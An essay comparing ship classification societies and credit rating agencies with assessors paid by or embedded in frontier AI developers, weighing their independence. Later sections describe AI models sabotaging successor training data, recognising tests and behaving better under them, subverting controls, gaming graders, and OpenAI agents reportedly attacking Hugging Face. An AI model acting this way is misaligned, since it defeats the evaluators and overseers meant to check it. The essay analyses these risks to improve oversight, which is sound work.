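# Could certifiers paid by AI developers credibly assure frontier AI? Lessons from ship classification societies

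## How ships are certified and how frontier AI is assessed

A classification society is a private body that writes technical rules for ships, surveys ships against those rules and certifies the ones that comply. A ship with a current certificate is "in class". The practice dates to 1760, when marine insurers at Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a committee to have ships examined before insuring them. According to *Classification societies*, an information paper from IACS, the industry's main association, the committee graded each hull A, E, I, O or U and each ship's equipment good, middling or bad. Numbers later replaced the equipment grades, which is where the expression "A1" comes from. Societies have since dropped most of the grading, so a ship is now either in class or out of it. The shipowner or builder now usually pays the society, instead of the insurer.

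Seven leading societies founded the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) in 1968, and it now has twelve members. More than 50 other organisations offer some form of classification. IACS's *Annual Review 2024* (2025) reports that its members class 57,283 of the world's 73,148 merchant ships, or 78 percent, and 1,391 million of 1,485 million gross tons (a measure of a ship's enclosed volume), or about 94 percent. The percentages differ because ships outside IACS are smaller. On these figures, they average about 5,900 gross tons, compared with about 24,300 for ships classed by members. The claim that IACS members class over 90 percent of the world fleet is therefore true of tonnage but not of the number of ships. The largest member, the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), classes more than 300 million gross tons, according to ABS (2026).

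Governments oversee ships as flag states and port states. The flag state is the country where a ship is registered and whose law applies to it. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges the flag state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships. The port state is any country where the ship calls. Its inspectors may board a foreign ship and, if they find serious defects, keep it in port until the owner fixes them.

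### One ship, from the drawings to the first renewal

Before a shipyard cuts any steel for a new bulk carrier, a ship that carries loose cargo such as grain or ore, the classification society's engineers check the design plans against the society's rules. Since April 2006, every IACS member has had to apply the association's Common Structural Rules, without exceptions, to the hulls of new bulk carriers and double-hull oil tankers, though a member may require more. On most other matters, the members share minimum requirements that a society can depart from if it notifies the others and gives technical reasons.

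Surveyors then visit the shipyard to verify that the builder is following the approved plans. They also visit the factories that supply the steel, engine, generators and large castings, and they join the sea trials. If everything is satisfactory, the builder or owner requests a certificate and the society assigns class.

Suppose the certificate runs for five years from 15 April 2026. To keep it, the owner has to present the ship for a fixed programme of surveys.

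| Survey | When it falls due for this ship | What the surveyor does |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | Within three months either side of each 15 April | Inspects the hull, equipment and machinery in general terms and witnesses some tests; takes from several hours to a few days |
| Intermediate | Between January 2028 and July 2029 | Makes the further checks that the rules specify, which grow stricter with age and may include dry-docking and ultrasonic measurement of the steel |
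| Bottom | Twice in the five years, at most 36 months apart | Examines the outside of the hull, in dry dock or afloat |
| Renewal, or "special" | By 15 April 2031, with a start possible at the fourth annual survey | Examines structure and machinery extensively, with thickness measurements and tests; can take several weeks |

Boilers and the propeller shaft are surveyed on separate schedules. Even so, the society sees little of the ship. A surveyor may be on board only once in twelve months, and IACS states that it is "neither possible nor expected" for them to scrutinise the whole structure. The surveyor examines the ship visually and checks a sample of parts in detail, chosen from experience of where ships of that age corrode, crack or carry the most stress. Between visits, the society depends on the owner, who must report damage without delay and arrange a survey if there is any doubt.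 The owner is best placed to know about a defect, but also has to pay for the repair.

Suppose that in 2029 the surveyor finds that rust has thinned some of the steel frames in one hold beyond the permitted limit. If the thinning affects the ship's strength or watertightness, the owner must normally repair it promptly and thoroughly. But the surveyor may accept a temporary repair for a limited time. The society then issues a condition of class, which requires the owner to complete specified work by a specified date. In the meantime, the ship stays in class and can keep trading.

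If an annual survey is still undone on 15 July, the ship's class is suspended automatically. If a repair is overdue, the society must decide whether to suspend class, and it may agree to postpone the deadline before it passes. IACS also concedes that societies record survey dates and similar particulars without systematically monitoring them, so a ship can meet the conditions for suspension before anyone at the society notices. The system's strictness therefore depends a good deal on the society's judgement, exercised when the client has most to gain from leniency.

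If a suspension lasts more than six months, the society withdraws class. It reports suspensions and withdrawals to the owner and the flag state, tells the insurers if they ask, and publishes them on its website and through shipping databases such as Equasis.

### Work for the owner and work for the flag state

Everything described so far is a private service that the society performs under its own rules. Most societies that class a ship also certify it on behalf of a government. International conventions, chiefly the Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), set out what a ship must have and leave the flag state to ensure that it complies. Many flag states lack the engineers or the worldwide offices to do this themselves. Smeele and Stevens, two law scholars at Erasmus University, add in their research outline *Classification societies and the public interest* that some don't want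 to. The conventions allow such a state to authorise a classification society as its "recognised organisation", and a written agreement between the two specifies how much of the work the state delegates.

The two jobs differ in content and accountability. Class rules cover the hull, propulsion, steering, power supply and similar systems, but generally leave out life-saving appliances and the number and qualifications of the crew. Statutory surveys, which a society carries out for the flag state, include checks of lifeboats, fire-fighting gear and pollution-prevention equipment. For this statutory work, the society answers to the flag state.

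In practice, though, class and statutory surveys overlap. Surveyors carry them out together where they can, and where a class survey already covers a convention requirement, its result normally counts as the statutory one. SOLAS also requires ships to meet the structural, mechanical and electrical rules of a recognised society, or national standards that are equally safe, which gives a private body's rules nearly the force of law. For the same reason, if a society withdraws a ship's class, the flag state will generally invalidate the ship's safety certificates for construction and equipment.

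IACS members generally do statutory work only on ships that they class, except for certifying safety management and security. An owner who chooses a society to class a ship therefore usually also chooses the government's inspector, provided that the flag state has authorised that society. Smeele and Stevens see a difficulty in this double role, because societies acting for flag states may have to take decisions against their own interests or those of fellow societies.

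### Who relies on the certificate, and for what

Insurers were the first to use ship classification. Charterers, who hire ships, soon wanted to know the ships' condition too, as did cargo owners and public authorities. Lenders also have an interest, because the ship is commonly their security. According to Smeele and Stevens, an owner without a class certificate now finds it "entirely impossible" to operate a vessel commercially. Users also look at more than whether a ship is classed. For example, a performance scheme run by the shipowners' association BIMCO ranks participating ships partly by their conditions of class.

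A class certificate attests only that the ship complied with the society's published rules at the time of the survey, which is less than most of these users would like to know. IACS states that the certificate does not guarantee safety, fitness or seaworthiness, and does not cover how the crew runs or maintains the ship between inspections. The reason given is lack of control, since the society does not man or operate the ship and cannot know what happens to the steel in the eleven months after the surveyor leaves.

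That is a fair reason when it comes to crew and upkeep, but a weaker one for defects already present on the day of the survey, which a survey exists to find. An insurer covering next winter's voyages gets evidence about only a sample of the ship's structure, as it was last spring. The careful wording also has a legal use, since people who suffer losses do sue societies over negligent surveys. The shipping industry evidently finds the certificate useful, since it demands one from almost every commercial ship. But the certificate is an informed opinion about compliance with a rule book, and its value depends on how good the rules are, how thoroughly the surveyor inspected the ship and whether the society was willing to refuse a certificate.

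### Frontier AI developers and their assessors

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those that perform no more than a year behind the best available, so the systems that qualify change as the technology improves. An assessor, such as the nonprofit METR, is an outside organisation that tests a frontier developer's models or examines its safety practices. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which a model works through a problem, and to unpublished information about how they use and monitor AI in-house. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a public report after the companies approved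 which confidential details it could include. Assessors also examine written arguments, as METR (2026) did when it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on the danger of models automating research and development. Sometimes they check the developer's own tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to find out how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception.

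Some of this work now begins before the product is finished. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them, or on their successors, during training, testing and use within the company. Apollo had made the case for such access two months earlier in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argued that outsiders had usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release, whereas some of the gravest risks arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before that. These risks can also depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Ship surveyors inspect during construction for a similar reason, since the plating hides some welds once the hull is finished.

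One argument for outside assessors is that much of what an insurer, an investor or a government would want to know about a frontier model is secret, some of it for good reason, and takes expertise to interpret. Publication alone is therefore not enough, and someone has to examine it on their behalf. The other argument concerns incentives. Brundage and colleagues argue that a developer racing to release a product has a conflict of interest when it judges whether the product is safe enough, and that safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. They point to flaws that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found before release and that developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outside testing can work, but both bodies belong to governments, so it is not evidence about assessors whom developers pay.

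AI has no equivalent yet to a ship being in class. Developers and assessors mostly work under individual contracts, with few settled standards for how they should deal with each other. An AI assessment also goes out of date much sooner than a ship's certificate. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make a sound conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want a system of private auditing with published levels of assurance and continuous monitoring. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

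Ship classification societies have for generations been paid by the parties they judge. Smeele and Stevens describe them as "instructed and paid for by interested parties" while they set standards meant to protect everyone affected by shipping. Their record helps in judging whether an assessor funded by a frontier AI developer could give assurance that insurers, governments and the public would have good reason to believe, mainly on the premise that this assessor would also be paid by the party it judges.

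## Whether a certifier can be independent of the party that pays it

A certifier is independent of a client to the extent that the client can change the verdict only by changing what is being certified. A shipowner who is refused a certificate may rightly obtain one by replacing corroded frames. If the owner instead obtains it by threatening to move forty ships to another classification society, the certifier was not independent.

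Clients can apply that kind of pressure in several ways. The most obvious is financial, and its strength depends on how much of the certifier's income one client supplies and whether the client can withdraw it after an unwelcome result. The people who make the decision may also owe their positions to the client or own a stake in what they judge. A client that chooses the standard, the tests or the time allowed can get a favourable answer even from an honest assessor. And if a certifier needs the client's consent to publish, it may reach the right verdict without anyone outside learning of it.

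Classification societies do better on some of these counts than on others, and they are weakest on financial independence. They write the rules and set the programme of surveys, so an owner who has chosen a society has little further say over scope. They also publish suspensions and withdrawals of class.

Independence is separate from competence, which is the ability to recognise a defect, and from access, which is the chance to see it. In 1855 Lloyd's Register dismissed David Crighton, its surveyor at Dundee for 21 years, because it wanted someone with the skills of a modern shipwright. More than fifty local shipowners met to defend him and insisted that he had never taken a bribe. That may well have been true, but it did not answer the Register's complaint, which was about his competence. *Local knowledge, global change* (Jones, 2023) recounts the case and notes how often the owners brought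 up bribery, which suggests that they thought the Register suspected it. Access and independence can also conflict, because the people closest to a client usually see the most.

### How shipowners came to pay

According to Lloyd's Register's *Brief history*, subscriptions to the first register, the annual Register Book begun in 1764, funded the surveyors. The subscribers were mostly underwriters, who insure ships for a premium. The University of Oxford's *The "A1" Reputation of the Lloyd's Register of Shipping* describes a committee of eleven, almost all of them underwriters, and penalties for any subscriber who showed the book to an outsider. One purpose of the book was to catch builders and owners who misdescribed their ships.

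This arrangement kept owners' money out of the register but did not make it impartial. In 1797 the committee changed its rules so that a ship built in London could stay in the first class for thirteen years, but an identical ship from another British port for only eight. More than 40 percent of that year's new ships came from those other ports. An underwriter who relies on a grade loses money if it is too high but very little if it is too low, so a register run for underwriters could treat owners unfairly at little cost to its subscribers.

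The shipowners responded with their own register. Their Society of Merchants, Shipowners and Underwriters, which Royal Museums Greenwich's *Lloyd's Register Of Shipping* dates to 1797, published its first volume in 1799. It became known as the Red Book, after its cover, and the older register as the Green Book. According to a short history by the company Codie, the owners rated almost every ship A1, but figures from later years fit poorly with that claim. *The Lloyd's Register Archive* (Wilcox, Phillipson and colleagues, 2025) tallied the Red Book's grades from 1809 to 1833 and found that the first-class share gradually fell while the second-class share rose. That trend would be unlikely in a register that existed to flatter owners, although grades then depended heavily on a ship's age and the fleet may simply have been getting older.

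Both books lost subscribers. Between 1800 and 1833, the Green Book fell from 233 to 163 and the Red Book from 125 to 75. The underwriters admitted in 1829 that they had lost an average of £500 a year for twenty years. Most ships appeared in both books, and the University of Oxford case study concludes that competition had made the grades less accurate, because readers suspected both sides of grading for political reasons. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *19th century Register Books* records that the two merged in 1834, on the advice of a committee of inquiry, as Lloyd's Register of British and Foreign Shipping.

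Neither of the old registers had charged builders for including a ship. The merged register came to get most of its income from surveys it sold to owners. According to Codie, who cites no document for this, the reason was that sales of the book could not cover the cost of a better system of surveys, which a joint committee had proposed in 1826, and the government refused to help. A rough calculation makes this explanation plausible. In 1834 the register's 721 subscribers brought in about £2,270 at the ordinary rate of three guineas (£3.15), and London's four major marine insurance companies agreed to pay another £420 between them. Thirteen surveyors at £150 to £200 a year and a principal surveyor at £500 cost between £2,450 and £3,100, before printing, premises and the other surveyors (Wilcox and colleagues count 63 surveyors in total). Some subscribers paid a higher rate, but subscriptions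 can barely have covered the wages.

The year in which owners' fees overtook subscriptions is uncertain. Wilcox and colleagues report that few of the Register's records survive from before 1834 and that the minutes of its finance sub-committee are lost. The economic reason for the change is clearer. Readers can share a book, which the underwriters had tried to prevent with fines, but each ship needs its own survey.

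The merger changed who governed the Register as well as who paid for it. The new committee had eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners, so owners held only a third of the seats even though they came to supply most of the money. In 1874 the committee made a minimum freeboard, the height of the deck above the waterline, compulsory for classed ships, although this reduced owners' cargo space. Parliament did not put the rule into law until 1890. When the Register suspended a steamer's class, the owners sued and lost. The judge ruled in 1878 that the Register's chief duty was "not to shipowners, but to the public who employ ships". This record is about the best evidence that a certifier can take owners' fees and still act against their wishes. The Register's size also helped. By 1888 it classed 58 percent of the world's shipping capacity, and an owner who left it had fewer alternatives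 than owners have now.

### Surveyors who lived among their clients

A classification society can be independent as an organisation even if its surveyors are not. Most of the first surveyors Lloyd's Register hired in the 1830s were local men who stayed in one port for their whole careers. The surveyor at Portsmouth kept trading as a coal merchant. John Brunton, hired at Sunderland, had been a shipbuilder there and had nearly gone bankrupt the year before. The Register forbade surveyors to own shares in ships, yet William Cuming, its surveyor at Plymouth, left his "shares of vessels" to his wife in 1840. In 1851 Matthew Poppelwell, the surveyor at Newcastle, led a public meeting of shipowners and spoke on behalf of the shipowners' society.

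The committee in London responded with inspections, pay and transfers between ports. From 1840 a group of senior officers toured a few ports each year to check the surveyors' work. On a visit to Stockton, they judged that £100 a year was too little for the local surveyor to live as his position required, which Jones reads as a worry about bribes. From about 1850 the Register also paid surveyors to move. Henry Boolds, for example, joined in London in 1855 on £150 a year, then worked in Newcastle, Greenock, North Shields and Newcastle again, and was earning £700 by the end. The employment records that Jones examined show that the Register began rotating its surveyors about sixteen years after it started, although the University of Oxford case study gives the impression that it did so from the beginning.

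Jones sees both a loss and a gain in the Register's policy of moving surveyors around. These surveyors were outside the social life of the shipyards just as builders were learning to work with iron and steam, and the Register put little value on what a local surveyor could have learned from those builders. It gave up some access for independence. Placing assessors inside an AI company would involve the opposite tradeoff, because it would give them more access but could make them less independent.

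### The reputation argument in numbers

Defenders of owner-paid certification usually argue that a certifier's business depends on its reputation, so it would be foolish to damage that reputation for one fee. A simple model shows when this is true.

Suppose that a certifier has n clients, each of whom brings an equal share, 1/n, of its business. One of them presents a ship that ought to fail. If the certifier refuses the certificate, the client leaves and the certifier loses 1/n. If it passes the ship, it keeps the client but takes a risk. With probability q the false pass comes to light, and the certifier then loses a share L of all its business. Its expected loss from the false pass is q times L, so honesty pays only if

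qL > 1/n.

Suppose a certifier has 1,000 clients and would lose everything if caught being dishonest (L = 1). It makes more money by being honest as long as the chance of exposure is above 1/1,000, or 0.1 percent. With four clients, the chance has to exceed 1/4, or 25 percent. Four is a realistic number for AI, since that is how many developers gave METR access to their internal models for its 2026 report. A smaller L raises both thresholds.

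| Share of business lost if caught (L) | Chance of exposure needed with 1,000 clients | Chance of exposure needed with 4 clients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | Above 0.1 percent | Above 25 percent |
| 50 percent | Above 0.2 percent | Above 50 percent |
| 25 percent | Above 0.4 percent | No chance is high enough |
| 10 percent | Above 1 percent | No chance is high enough |

A certifier with 1,000 clients has good reason to be honest even if a scandal would cost it only a tenth of its business. If it has only four clients and a scandal would cost it no more than 25 percent of its business, it has no financial reason to refuse any of them, even if it is sure to be caught. Reputation therefore protects the public much better when a certifier has many small clients than when it has a few large ones.

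The assumptions are crude, and some favor the societies. IACS members class an average of nearly 4,800 ships each, but n is smaller than that because owners and shipyards bring ships in batches. If one owner has 240 of a society's 4,800 ships and the fee is the same for every ship, that owner supplies 5 percent of the business. The chance of exposure then has to exceed 5 percent even at L = 1, compared with about 0.02 percent for the owner of a single ship. An owner who leaves can also take away advisory fees, since Smith's *On a flood tide* describes societies as both assessing ships and advising their owners.

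The model also assumes that a refused client always leaves, but many owners do the repair instead. If a refusal drives the client away only half the time, the threshold halves, and if every other certifier would refuse the same ship, the society loses nothing by being honest. How much a society risks by refusing therefore depends largely on how easily owners can find a more lenient competitor.

Another reason false passes are unlikely to be exposed is that few are as obvious as a certificate for a ship that is falling apart. When a surveyor accepts a temporary repair or a society postpones a deadline, others could defend the decision, and if the ship sinks, the evidence may be lost with it.

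A certifier's incentive to refuse unfit ships also depends on how many of its clients are unfit. The inequality deals with one unfit ship at a time, but a certifier can lose the same reputation only once. Suppose a society has 1,000 clients (n), would lose 50 percent of its business if exposed (L), and runs an independent 1 percent risk of exposure for each false pass (q). If 100 clients are unfit, refusing them all costs 10 percent of the business. Passing them all carries a 63 percent chance of at least one exposure, for an expected loss of about 32 percent, so the society does much better by refusing them. But if 600 clients are unfit, refusing them costs 60 percent, while passing them can cost no more than 50. The risk to its reputation therefore deters a society from passing unfit ships when most of its ships are good, but has little effect when most are bad.

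Finally, the model assumes a single decision-maker who weighs everything. De Bruyne defends a similar assumption in *Tort Law and the Regulation of Classification Societies*, on the ground that societies are professional bodies that can calculate costs and benefits more coolly than, say, a motorist. That is reasonable for a head office but less so for a surveyor in a distant port, who may win goodwill today by issuing a certificate that causes trouble for head office ten years later. Lloyd's Register needed to move its surveyors around because their interests did not always match those of head office.

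### What happened when a bond rater changed its payer

Smeele and Stevens compare classification societies with credit rating agencies, which publish opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The comparison is useful because the two largest agencies switched from charging investors, who rely on ratings, to charging issuers, the borrowers whose bonds they rate. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974.

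*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the four-year gap to isolate the effect of who pays. It compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout, so its ratings serve as the benchmark. If the economy had made bonds safer in 1974, both agencies' ratings should have risen.

While S&P still charged investors, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20 percent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the average issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

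S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, which Jiang and colleagues measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. The reputation model predicts something similar, since a certifier loses more income by refusing a client who pays more. A later study that Review of Finance summarises found that the agencies gave their most optimistic ratings to the types of security that earned them the most.

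But higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same change of payer and found that issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default than investor-paid ones. Companies that an issuer-paid agency rated higher than an investor-paid one also tended to earn higher profits later. The proposed explanation is that a contract with the agency encourages an issuer to share private information, so S&P may have raised its ratings because it had learned more. As in the surveyor's dilemma, closeness to the client brings better access.

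Both accounts could be partly true. The information account fits the riskier bonds quite well, since private information matters most where default is a real possibility. It is less able to explain why ratings should rise with the expected fee.

Charging investors does not remove the conflict either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports an experiment in which participants gave a company a higher rating when their agency's important client stood to gain from the company's success, and a lower one when the client had bet against it. The bias shrank when the company's own investors were sophisticated enough to scrutinise the rating. The London underwriters' thirteen-year rule seems to reflect a similar conflict.

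*Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (2025) compares three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay, and finds no general advantage for either payment model. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch, also issuer-paid, was less strict and no more accurate. The agencies differ in more than who pays them, so the study is weaker evidence about the effect of payment than the 1974 switch, when a single agency changed who paid it. It does show that who pays a certifier is, on its own, a poor guide to whether to trust it.

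### The societies' reply and the cost of a scandal

In 2003 Robert Somerville, then head of ABS, addressed the criticism. "It is immaterial to us who pays," he said, "but we must charge for the services we provide" (Marine Link, *What Should be the Role of Class?*, 2003). He asked the shipping industry either to support the existing system or to change it.

The societies could point to ships they had dropped. DNV, the Norwegian society, said its scheme for finding substandard ships had led it to remove 32 vessels so far that year, and that another 40 were under special surveillance. This is evidence that societies do refuse business, but the model would predict it, because a large society loses little by dropping 32 poor ships, particularly when a recent oil spill has made it more likely and more damaging to be caught classing them.

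Somerville's own speech gives a reason to think payment may matter. He complained that shipyards played one society off against another to save 250 tons of steel in a tanker weighing some 38,000 tons empty, and he described owners who would do everything possible to put off repairs. The pressure he described came from the customer's power to choose the society. If someone else chose, it might matter much less who paid. In practice, the party that pays usually also chooses, and an experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat changed both who chose the auditor and who paid.

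The hardest part of the model to measure is how much a scandal harms a classification society. RINA, the Italian society, had classed the tanker Erika, which sank off France in December 1999. ABS had classed the Prestige, which broke up off Spain in 2002 and spilled about 64,000 tons of oil. Whatever the courts later decided about fault, few events in shipping could damage a certifier's reputation more publicly. Yet by August 2003 RINA's managing director was chairman of IACS, and De Bruyne still listed both societies among his leading examples in 2019. ABS is now the largest IACS member.

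L was therefore less than 1 for both. We can't tell how much less from their survival, because a society could lose a third of its fleet and still survive, and we can't tell from ABS's size today how many owners left in 2003. L also depends on how soon clients return, since it counts lost years as well as lost clients. If a scandal drives away 30 percent of the business for two of the next twenty years, L is only about 3 percent, whereas a refused client may never return.

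There are reasons to expect L to be modest in shipping. The people who suffer from an oil spill are mostly not the society's customers. Shipowners are, and they have no commercial reason to leave while insurers, charterers and flag states still accept the society's certificates. Competing societies also share some of the harm. Somerville expected every tanker spill to bring further regulation, which would bind all the societies and not only the one that had classed the ship.

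Rating agencies have had a similar experience. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) reports that S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage-backed securities that contributed to the financial crisis, and that they remain the two major agencies. It also reports critics' view that payment by issuers distorts ratings to the extent that neither lost reputation nor regulatory penalties deter the agencies. This is the same condition as in the reputation model, with regulatory penalties added to L.

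An AI assessor might have more to lose than ABS did. A small organisation that sells little except its credibility has no thousands of routine surveys to sustain it after a scandal, so its L could be close to 1. But if its whole income came equally from four developers, honesty would still be in its financial interest only if the chance of exposure were above one in four, and a failure that stays inside a developer's own offices may never become public. Income from other sources would lower that threshold considerably. If the four developers together provided only a tenth of the assessor's income, in equal shares, and it would lose all its income if exposed, the threshold would be 2.5 percent.

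## Who assesses frontier AI developers in 2026, and on what terms

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier developers promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team that would check whether Anthropic kept to its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its training methods and finished models. He compared the team to the supervisors who sometimes sit alongside a bank's staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the pledge and rejects the comparison. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), his promise followed news of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform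 for sharing AI models, in July.

Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which seems to commit them to less. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, which a company could do without giving anyone the access an employee has. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI presented its November agreements as honouring the Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September.

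### What the two companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, giving six METR staff company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR will publish its risk assessments and that Anthropic has no veto over its conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive information. The consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio also evaluate Anthropic, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

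On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Length and output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; two public reports |
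| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, by examining the model's internal workings | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication along the way |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); later, OpenAI's monitoring | Two assessments, the second agreed only in preliminary form |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

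Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be free to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo's team may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance, and if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

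None of the assessors appears to have a right to continue its work. Transluce lists its terms in more detail than the others, and the list contains nothing on early termination. Its pilot ends after six weeks and Apollo's after four months, and further work needs OpenAI's consent. Gyges argues that Anthropic can also withdraw METR's authority at any time. A bank can't withdraw its examiners' authority, because their powers come from the law.

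### Why assessors want to be inside

An outside tester who receives a model shortly before release can examine what it can do and how it behaves under test. OpenAI has opened some of its work to such testers since GPT-4. In an account of its external testing, OpenAI describes giving outside groups early versions of a model before release, and for GPT-5 it arranged assessments of the model's autonomy, deception and skill at cyberattack, among other things.

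These tests still miss the risks of internal use. Suppose a model has been writing the company's code for months and inserts a flaw into the training data for its successor. A tester who examines the successor just before release would have to guess that something had gone wrong earlier. Testing cannot reveal which agents the company monitored, who read the alerts or what permissions the earlier model had, and whether anyone caught the flaw depended on these.

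Apollo Research argues that tests on the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. The point about timing is persuasive, but an embedded assessor might also have missed the attack, since OpenAI's own staff had full access and did not prevent it.

The other weakness of testing is that models increasingly recognise tests. A ship's corroded frame is just as thin when a surveyor measures it, but a model that recognises a test can behave better than usual. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the situations it doesn't recognise as tests, and never in those it does. If it recognises none of the tests, an assessor who runs 1,000 should see about ten failures, and has only about one chance in 23,000 of seeing none. If it recognises 90 percent of them, the assessor should expect one failure, and the chance of seeing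 none rises to 37 percent. A clean result is then weak evidence of how the model behaves in use. The assessor can't correct for this without knowing how often the model recognised the tests, which a model that hides its misbehaviour may also hide.

Inside access helps with this because the assessor can look at records of ordinary work, where the model had no particular reason to suspect a test. Apollo Research has designed its pilot at OpenAI around four claims:

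- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls;
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- if a model reasoned its way towards it, that reasoning would be detectable.

Much of the assurance depends on the last claim. A log with no recorded attempts is reassuring only if the monitors would have noticed an attempt, just as a satisfactory thickness reading is useful only if the gauge works. If Apollo finds that the relevant reasoning can go unnoticed, its evidence for the third claim will also weaken, however many logs it reads.

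### Money and other business

Unlike classification societies, which depend on shipowners' fees, the best-known AI assessors mostly don't depend on fees from the developers they assess. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and desks. METR raises donations, and its practice has been to refuse payment for evaluations while accepting free use of models and computing credits. It is less clear whether OpenAI pays Apollo or Goodfire.

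Accenture fits the shipping pattern much better, because Anthropic pays it to place evaluators inside the company (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic conceded when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better.

In September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), that sets five conditions for a credible assessment. The signatories include the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Several others work for assessors, among them the chief executive of Transluce, so the letter is partly a bid by suppliers for better terms. The conditions may still be right, since assessors may well know best where a client can apply pressure.

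The letter's first condition is independence. Developers should not own or govern an assessor or have other significant commercial business with it, and the assessor should accept no reward that depends on its findings. It should also keep editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. The letter does not rule out a fee as such. A shipowner's fee would meet this condition, because the society charges for the survey whether or not the ship passes. The owner's money was dangerous because the society also wanted the next contract. The letter's fourth condition comes closer to addressing this problem. It calls for funding that would continue even after an assessor reached unflattering conclusions, and for protection from retaliatory lawsuits.

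Some of the current assessors look weakest on the rule against doing other business with the developers they assess. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to bring Claude, Anthropic's model, to large companies. An evaluation that embarrassed Anthropic could therefore make Claude less attractive to Accenture's clients and cost Accenture well more than the evaluation fee. Paying Accenture through a neutral fund would not remove that conflict.

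Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a firm that its client might one day buy has far more at stake than a fee. Hiring Goodfire to debug a training run is fine, but an insurer or a government should not count it as an outside check.

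Apollo's difficulty is closer to that of reviewing its own work. It previously worked with OpenAI to stress-test training intended to stop models from scheming, or covertly pursuing their own aims. It will now judge whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their controls. Yet some of the joint work was unflattering to OpenAI. One study found that, as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what their grader would reward over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. Such experience is also the main reason to choose Apollo for the job.

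Personal ties are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic. Its position resembles that of the Sunderland shipbuilder who became a surveyor at Sunderland. But few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them come from the same community, so applying the auditors' standard today would exclude many of the most competent assessors. Disclosure is a reasonable second best for now, though it will become harder to justify as the field grows.

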